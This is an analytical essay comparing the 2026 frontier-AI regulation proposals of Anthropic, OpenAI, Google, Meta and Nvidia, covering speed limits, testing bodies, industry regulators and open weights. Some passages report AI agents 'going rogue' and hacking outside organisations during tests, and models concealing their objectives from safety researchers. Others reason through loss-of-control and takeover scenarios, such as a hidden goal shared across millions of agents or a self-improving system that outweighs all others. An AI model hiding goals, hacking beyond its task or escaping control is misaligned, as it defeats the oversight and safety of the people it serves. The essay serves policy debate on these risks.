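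The September plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, an arrangement borrowed from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

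*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for a federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI* shows how far these principles go beyond the June framework.

| Principle | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|
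| Risk assessment | Every six months, with updates at major releases | Each time a frontier model enters training or internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Authorities could stop releases | Authorities could stop releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to the best models and unredacted reports | Employee-like access inside the company |
| Speed limit | None | A wait before a much more capable model can help improve the next one |
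| Pacing | None | No training or deployment past set capability levels without matching gains in safety |

The most important change is the shift in focus from the release of models to what happens inside the company. A lab can use a new model for research months before selling it, or without ever selling it. A power to block releases would therefore do little about recursive self-improvement, the danger that now worries Amodei most.

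The speed limit sets a minimum time between model generations, which Amodei recommends be 60 to 90 days. Even if training a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, each building the next. Older models could continue doing research during the wait. The rule would cause little delay while generations are many months apart, and would matter more as the cycle shortened. It would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last.

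Amodei also thinks a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### The role of China

Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to their adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. The Decoder called the proposal "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

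Anthropic makes a similar argument in a paper about AI leadership in 2028. The paper describes a future in which the US government fails to close the gaps in its export controls, Chinese companies use American computing power to catch up or pull ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies start from a strong position and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

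By September Amodei wanted to keep the export controls and also talk to China about safety. In November he welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. He also supports three chip bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for research, but according to Parekh, he estimates that America's lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. American companies could not take the full time without losing that lead unless export controls slow China's progress or China agrees to slow down too.

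### What Anthropic says it has done voluntarily

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that the company is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

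The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Amodei reports that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Anthropic has also adopted its own speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

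These steps are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than an essay would be, because delays can reduce a company's revenue and its lead over rivals. Investors did not seem alarmed, however, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The public can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but only people inside the company can check the 14-day rule, so the public must rely largely on the embedded evaluators, who have begun work.

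### Objections

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, points out that the labs are free to slow down without a law. Anthropic's own delay supports his point. But the 14 days in the company's speed limit are less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei recommends for everyone, which shows how little a lab may do alone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. A law would impose the same wait on Anthropic's American rivals, removing much of the commercial disadvantage of waiting. Companies also cannot simply agree to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts such agreements.

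Sacks's point is more damaging if the danger is as urgent as Amodei believes. Anthropic could adopt a 60-day wait now, and its decision not to do so suggests that it puts keeping up with its rivals ahead of the safeguard it recommends.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's role. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

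Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in June that neither companies nor governments could safely be trusted with full control of AI, and in November he acknowledged that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Karpf's objection applies more to the September plan, which began with companies' own commitments, than to the November one, which would give public authorities the power to block models. The objection still matters for the details of a law, because a leading developer that helps choose the capability thresholds could favour ones that its own models can meet but its rivals' cannot.

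Some safety advocates think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state powers and on keeping companies liable for harm, but calls the safety standard Anthropic is setting for the industry "woefully inadequate". Amodei assumes that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz complains that he doesn't argue for this. If the assumption is wrong, a short wait between generations of models would only delay a catastrophe.

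Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks that concession weakens the case for racing to build the most powerful models. Amodei answers that a company in the lead has more influence over the others, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, though he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

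## The case of OpenAI and Google for testing and certification

OpenAI and Google published their own plans for regulating frontier AI in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic. Both companies accept outside checks on frontier developers, but unlike Amodei, neither asks for a government agency that could forbid a release. OpenAI wants the government to test the most capable models but let developers decide whether to release them. Google wants developers to certify their own compliance to a regulator that the industry pays for.

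### How OpenAI's requests changed

In 2023 Altman proposed a licensing agency that could revoke a company's licence, a stronger power over developers than anything in OpenAI's current plan. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed the idea. According to the technology site OnMSFT, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, thought licensing was worth exploring but preferred to spread regulation across existing agencies, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in a leading role.

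By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for much less. When the Trump administration invited proposals for an AI action plan, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector", as Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) describes a proposal in which companies could voluntarily have their models tested by a reshaped US AI Safety Institute, the body that became CAISI, in exchange for protection from liability under dozens of state laws.

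That August, OpenAI (2025) similarly asked California to avoid duplicating commitments the company had already made. It had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and it had agreed to let CAISI test its models for abilities relevant to national security.

OpenAI now wants mandatory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Lehane wrote that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He explained that the recent jump in capabilities was why OpenAI was supporting some state bills it had not endorsed before. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that the call came after some of the company's agents had gone rogue.

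Politics probably mattered too. The industry had repeatedly failed to get a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a company that cannot prevent state laws has good reason to want a single federal one. OpenAI has therefore asked for stricter rules since 2025, but it has not gone back to asking for licensing.

### Reverse federalism

In a Politico interview reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, Lehane said OpenAI wanted a group of big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice while Congress was deadlocked. Congress could later write the shared rules into federal law and preempt state laws on the same risks. Lehane calls this approach reverse federalism. Gizmodo instead describes it as an effort to make the patchwork of state rules as favourable to OpenAI as possible.

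In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) lists three things that state laws should have in common: a public safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that adding much more would lead to "policy creep". He also thinks states should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts, who can see classified information.

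On frontier safety, this plan would mostly have the states copy one another, although OpenAI praises them as laboratories of democracy. By September Lehane had relaxed the plan somewhat, writing that harmonising the laws did not mean freezing them. He also endorsed a Californian system for designating independent risk assessors, although OpenAI would still prefer a federal one.

The timing of federal preemption could determine whether the plan strengthens or weakens regulation. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes preempting state laws once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, but making testing compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Congress could pass the framework long before CAISI was ready, so state laws could be preempted well before testing became compulsory.

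In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that state laws could disappear before the federal system can function. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and the certified assessors in OpenAI's plan do not exist yet. The institute expects it to take years to develop both. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving state laws in force until CAISI is testing models, and OpenAI's wording would allow that.

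### Testing without a veto

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official, and its staff would have access to classified computers and the government's experts on weapons and cyberattacks.

Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. Its staff would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, then recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

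OpenAI writes in its blueprint that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". Pielemeier and colleagues, who worked from OpenAI's policy agenda and Lehane's July essay, had found this question unanswered. Under the blueprint, if CAISI misses its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty.

OpenAI argues for these limits mainly on the grounds of speed. In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, it says that the people who defend critical infrastructure need the best tools quickly, and that a predictable review would serve them better than an "unpredictable bottleneck". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about hacking had pushed officials into improvising regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's own GPT-5.6.

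The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, because of the deadline, the test is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. An administration that disliked regulation could weaken the test just by understaffing CAISI. Understaffing would not weaken a veto in the same way, but an understaffed agency with a veto could hold up harmless models for months, which is what OpenAI fears.

Publishing CAISI's advice would still put some pressure on developers. If a company released a model against that advice, anyone who later sued it could use the advice as evidence, and OpenAI now says that the law should not grant blanket protection from liability. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, but under that rule agencies could still use a model that did badly in its evaluation.

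OpenAI wants two checks in addition to the developer's own tests and CAISI's. An independent auditor would examine each large developer's compliance once a year. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review what happens inside the company, including its use of highly capable unreleased models and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. These reviews would alert the government to dangers that a test at release would miss.

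### Who could order a slowdown

The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published the day after the blueprint repeats the plan for CAISI and says the United States should lead in setting international standards. Lehane had already suggested something more ambitious in May, a global body that might include China and could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, technical experts and others. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

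In September OpenAI shifted the focus of its proposals from releases to development. Lehane called for compatible international methods of measuring capabilities, managing risk and preserving human control. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Two weeks later Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

None of these documents names an authority that could make a company stop. OpenAI says it will stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, as its safety framework requires. CAISI would inform policymakers about how fast AI should advance, but would have no power to act on its findings. Congress could pass a law against a particular kind of model, but probably not in the weeks between a test and a release. OpenAI writes in the blueprint that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, but each lab would continue to set its own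 pace until governments gave some authority the power to stop them.

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted a body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. This overstates OpenAI's position, at least within the United States. Altman's forum might deny American technology to a country that broke the rules, but CAISI could not keep an American company's model from the public.

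The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that well-resourced frontier labs already do everything on OpenAI's September list. If so, the law would require little new from OpenAI. It could still be useful, because companies could no longer lawfully drop these practices when they become expensive.

### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization, which makes it sound more like a government agency than it would be. Industry would fund it, and an existing department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives.

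Google argues that frontier AI moves too fast for an ordinary bureaucracy, and that a private body could pay market salaries to hire people who understand the technology. It says the body's staff could hold security clearances, and that the body would also address the companies' reluctance to share information with one another. In 2023 Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. It now wants a new institution for frontier AI, but still wants existing law to cover everyday uses such as chatbots. An analysis in Tech Policy Press objects that by drawing this line, Google helps decide which harms count as AI problems.

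Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google dislikes defining such models by the computation used to train them, but would accept a temporary threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. The permanent definition would cover models that could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it might escape human control.

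Each member's published safety framework would have to set risk levels and the safeguards for each, and explain how the company protects unreleased model weights and responds to serious incidents. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Google does not say whether FARO could reject an attestation, or what penalty a false one would carry.

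Established audit firms would carry out the yearly audits. At first, they would check only whether a developer had followed its framework because, according to Google, nobody has agreed on substantive standards yet. Once FARO had adopted such standards, auditors could examine the models themselves.

Audited companies would get three protections:

- Auditors would work from a standard set of documents chosen in advance, such as the technical summaries that companies publish with their models.
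- A company could respond to the findings and submit a plan for corrections before the auditor completed the report.
- The final report would go to FARO in confidence.

Google would keep the auditor's whole report confidential, including any finding that a developer had ignored its own framework. Secrecy is easy to defend for some of this material, because details of a company's security weaknesses would help thieves. The limit on documents may matter more, because an auditor who sees only a standard set of papers could easily miss a problem that the company never wrote down in them.

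Google also hopes other governments will accept FARO's verification automatically under agreements with the United States. A body that American companies fund and partly govern would then influence which models could enter foreign markets.

### Where Hassabis goes further

In July Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It resembles the plan from his employer, Google, in its funding and federal oversight, but would give the new body much more to do. The body would test models itself, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. Over time it would write its own tests and keep them secret so that labs could not train their models to pass them.

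At first, developers would voluntarily share a model for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would in effect create a power to block deployment, though a private body under federal supervision would run the tests. The rule would cover foreign and open-weight models if they were capable enough.

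Hassabis would also test for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards, which bear directly on loss of control. He suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the situation became serious enough, an idea that does not appear in Google's paper.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Google's paper | Hassabis's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government | Industry | Mostly industry |
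| Who runs it | CAISI, a government body | A private body under a federal agency | A standards body with federal oversight |
| Step before release | Government test, compulsory once CAISI is ready | Developer's own attestation | Outside test, voluntary at first |
| Power to keep a model off the market | No | Not specified | Yes, once the test is compulsory |

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory, or who would judge that a slowdown was necessary. The labs would have a stake in both decisions. Thomas (2026), a lawyer's analysis of how such a regulator should work, describes the plan as a personal essay, and the weaker version that Google published does not commit the company to the stronger powers. But Hassabis runs the part of Google that builds Gemini. He told Axios that the other lab leaders broadly agreed with him, and that he wanted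 the new body working before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

### What FINRA's record suggests

Hassabis and Google both take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees, but its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which in effect delegates oversight to it (Claims Journal, 2026). Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel members.

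Thomas had proposed a similar regulator for AI in April, two months before Google did. Google's paper links to an earlier Lawfare article, which argues that financial regulators have refined this kind of supervised self-regulation for nearly a century. Supervised self-regulation lets companies that are each tempted to cut corners hold one another to the same rules.

FINRA's history gives reasons for caution. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, and found that those dealers had too much influence over the association. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. In 2009 a FINRA review found that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before it collapsed. The SEC also missed warnings about Stanford, so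 a government regulator would not necessarily have done better.

The 1996 case suggests that the government supervisor matters at least as much as the industry body, because the SEC forced the change. The number of members also matters. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm provides most of its money or expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. Any one of them could be an important source of funds for an AI regulator, and a dispute with one would involve a large part of the membership.

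### The three companies' standards body

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy at the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials then drafted an executive order. The fullest account of what happened next is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. It attributes the draft's failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

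The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing a standards body before Amodei's September call for pacing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, which came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

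By late September they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. That is close to Hassabis's timetable, but the body would lack government oversight, the part of the FINRA model that corrected the industry in 1996.

The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how labs should keep their existing voluntary commitments. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the growing amount of testing, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) found no account of how the authority would enforce its standards.

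Lehane insists that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. Anthropic, too, is helping to build the authority while asking for a government agency that can block releases. It is hard to predict whether the authority will make such laws more likely. It could give Congress tested standards to adopt or a reason to wait.

Companies outside the group worry instead about who controls the rules. The authority would decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation, and the working group did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading labs' control over who writes them.

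## The case of Meta and Nvidia for wide access without release delays

Mark Zuckerberg takes Gomez's worry about a cartel much further. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he argues that the main danger is the concentration of advanced AI in a few hands, and that the safest course is to give everyone access quickly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposes slowing down, but because he thinks safety is an engineering problem that companies can solve without new laws.

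### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence, which he describes as AI beyond human capacity, within the next few years. He says most other developers believe that, given enough time, researchers could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks this is impossible in principle because people disagree about which tradeoffs to make, and no technical method can satisfy conflicting interests. A single system would have to rank some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.

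If a few individuals, companies or governments control superintelligence, or if an AI system holds that power itself, Zuckerberg expects everyone else to do worse. He proposes spreading the power widely and letting competing interests check one another, as democracies do with political power.

He illustrates this with a lawsuit. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers than the other. Zuckerberg makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superhuman ability to break into computers could attack almost any system, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to find and fix security flaws first.

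PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, points out that Zuckerberg does not consider broad but unequal access. That outcome may be more likely than either case in the example. Meta plans to offer free versions of its agents and to auction extra computing power. Everyone might then have a superintelligent lawyer, but a litigant who could outbid the other side would have a better one.

Zuckerberg also redefines alignment. He argues that most labs use alignment to enforce one central set of values, whereas Meta wants each agent to share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He expects this approach to succeed commercially because people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them.

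The argument is most persuasive on secrecy. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since no outside system could then check them. He would rather see the models released. Amodei also worries about unreleased models, but he would let public authorities stop internal training.

However, people who disagree about almost everything can still agree that they want to be able to correct an AI system or switch it off. Preventing loss of control requires only this narrower kind of alignment, so his point about conflicting values does not show that doing so is impossible.

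### Meta's change of position on existential risk

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left the company in late 2025, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that the language models of the time could not plan, lacked lasting memory and did not understand the physical world, which made them less intelligent than a cat in important ways. He had also long maintained that intelligence alone does not give a machine a drive to dominate people.

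Zuckerberg now accepts much of what LeCun denied. He writes that AI may gain enough power to put humanity "in peril", and he calls how people will keep control over it the ultimate question. He concedes that a self-improving system might gain more effective computing power than everyone else combined. He does not think people can count on a superintelligence to be benevolent if nobody directs it. He argues that labs should watch the objectives of any self-improving system and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they see signs of harmful behaviour.

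Meta's policy has changed much less than its view of the danger. LeCun also favoured open models, and in 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta used to oppose restrictions partly because it considered the technology harmless in this respect. It now describes the technology as potentially dangerous to everyone but still opposes restrictions, so its argument depends almost entirely on the balance of power.

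### What Meta proposes instead of delays

Zuckerberg writes that any policy that slows American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He argues that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. He allows that if American labs were more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with a new risk might be safer. He mainly objects to a fixed review period for every model.

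Instead, labs would lend the government engineers and give it intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Officials could use these copies to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before the public, including criminals, had access to the finished model. This would give the government more warning than a test just before release. But an early copy would not show any dangerous abilities the model gained later in training, and Zuckerberg does not propose letting officials stop a release if they find a danger.

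Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Zuckerberg says it would be bad for anyone, including him, to decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he wants a similar process across the industry. But his majority of Meta's votes weakens the board's check on him, because he can replace the directors. PPC Land also points out a tension between adding a review before each release and warning that a month's delay is a national security risk.

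Zuckerberg is least certain about biological and chemical weapons. He says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, but admits that history is little guide. He would control physical materials more tightly than knowledge, speed up the approval of new treatments, and adjust the strategy if cases of harm began to appear.

In September, after Amodei called for pacing, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). As proof, he pointed out that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and had not asked rivals to do the same.

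Meta's delay of Muse supports Zuckerberg's argument less than he suggests. It shows that a company can slow down without a law. But if a month's delay threatens American leadership, it would presumably do so whoever causes it, and Meta chose to wait several months. Zuckerberg could reply that Muse is a consumer agent, and that delaying it harms the country less than delaying the most capable models would.

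### Whether a balance among users would hold

Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power over AI, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control it. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where nobody suggests making the kingdom safer by giving everyone a dragon. He notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during routine tests, and says Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that leaves no second chance, such as an engineered pandemic.

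Other critics made related points to the Associated Press (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, said Meta's models were among those that had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open models, but said that if everyone used Meta's, only Meta would benefit.

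The essay does allow a serious reply to Newton. Keeping superintelligence under tight control means putting someone in charge of it, which brings back the danger of concentrated power. An AI system that escaped would also be less frightening among many strong systems than if it had no equal. It would face billions of people with capable agents, several labs whose models had different values, and police and armed forces with more computing power than an ordinary attacker.

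This reply assumes that the other agents are under control. In the courtroom example, each lawyer works for a client, and a judge can enforce the rules on both lawyers. Suppose that millions of people use agents built on the same model, and that the model has learned to hide a goal of its own. Those agents would all have the same fault, so they could not be relied on to catch it in one another. Models from different labs would help if they did not share the fault.

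Zuckerberg argues that labs will have solved this problem by the time it matters, because billions of people will not adopt agents they cannot trust. But widespread adoption would show only that people found the agents useful and had not noticed a serious fault. Anthropic has told investors that models can conceal their objectives from its own safety researchers. Ordinary users are even less likely to detect hidden objectives.

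Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case, as Zuckerberg partly recognises. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. If nobody else improved, that system would outweigh all others combined once its share *s* of the world's computing power passed about 1% (100*s* > 1 − *s* when *s* > 1/101). As a safeguard, Zuckerberg says labs and cloud companies should devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. In this example, even 95% would not be enough, because a system using the remaining 5% could still outweigh the rest.

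The balance could survive if the improvement spread to everyone quickly, or if several labs achieved self-improvement at about the same time. In the second case, though, no person would direct the systems checking one another, and Zuckerberg himself doubts that people should depend on such systems.

His safeguard would also require considerable coordination. He writes that a lab that gives too little computing power to self-improvement will inevitably fall behind, so each lab has a reason to let the others hold back first. PPC Land notes that he doesn't specify a figure for the majority or explain how to verify it across companies. A limit that outsiders could verify would be a form of pacing and would face the same enforcement problem as Amodei's speed limit.

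Wide access therefore protects much better against people who would use AI to dominate others than against an AI system that nobody directs. It might add AI defenders against such a system, but somebody would first have to work out how to control them.

### Nvidia's case against new laws

Huang does not share Zuckerberg's concern about losing control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. A few weeks earlier, he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt things were out of control. The statements are compatible if he thinks such a lab has a problem with its product that does not endanger humanity as a whole.

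On 15 September, Huang and Amodei spoke separately at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Huang told the audience, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026). According to 정 (2026), he argued that companies can manage the risks if they have good enough test environments, that they can decline to release a product they have not shown to be safe, and that the market already keeps them in check. Huang said a company that finds a problem should pause and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

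Huang gave a fuller account to the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein a week later, which Dina (2026) summarised in *'Don't ship the product'*. He saw two engineering failures in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly, and it had not told them which methods were off limits in pursuing their objective. He said that labs should not ship a product they cannot control, and that if they have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

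That is stricter than anything in Zuckerberg's essay, but Huang doesn't make clear who would do the shutting down. If Congress passes no new laws, the decision will fall mostly to the labs, and courts will be able to punish them after someone has been harmed. Klein objected to trusting the labs to police themselves.

Huang also rejected the idea that competition prevents labs from slowing down on their own, saying that nobody is forcing them to release untested products. That is true, but the employees who signed the July statement were worried about what would happen if they waited and their rivals did not. Huang's point about priorities is stronger. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its designs, while most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that balance, and he supports third-party safety auditors.

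When Klein mentioned the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI destroys society, Huang called it irresponsible and said it had no basis in science. He recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, a forecast that proved wrong. That mistake about jobs is a reason to be wary of Hinton's estimate, but it does not support putting the risk at zero.

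### The July statement on open weights

Meta and Nvidia agree most closely on open weights. In July 2026 they joined Microsoft, Palantir and other companies in signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the US government not to restrict models that anyone can download and alter. Huang shared it in his first post on X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. The letter began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed during the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models.

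The signatories argue that open models lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and let many researchers look for flaws. They think closed models also carry risks, because attackers can breach them and because, if the world relies on only a few, one failure could affect many users. They add that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models.

They concede that open weights have "real and distinct risks". A developer cannot take back published weights, and altered versions are hard to trace. Yet they want protections based on demonstrated harms, much as Zuckerberg would wait for harmful examples of biological misuse before changing course. A company can respond to the first such example by withdrawing access to a closed model, but if the model is open, that example may come too late for the company to contain the misuse.

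Meta does not apply the principle to everything it makes. On the day Zuckerberg published his essay, the company released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer, and announced that developers would get access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg promised only to release "some" open models soon. Much of the wide access he describes would therefore come through services that Meta runs, so more people would be able to use AI than to control it.

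Zuckerberg also goes further than the letter on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The signatories defend it as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Zuckerberg wants to protect the general principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

### Chip exports and commercial interests

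Newton argues that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's business needs. Faster approval of data centres would help the company build, and looser rules on training data would help it in lawsuits from authors and artists. Legal protection for distillation would let it learn from other labs' stronger models. Meta has also set up political committees to oppose state AI laws.

The essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. PPC Land reports that capital spending reached $31.08 billion in the same quarter, and free cash flow fell to $784 million from $8.55 billion a year earlier. Spending on that scale gives Meta a strong interest in releasing its products without delay. Zuckerberg also promises that Meta's agents will serve their users' goals, but an agent shopping for someone will come across advertisers who pay Meta to influence what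 that person buys. He does not explain whose interests would come first.

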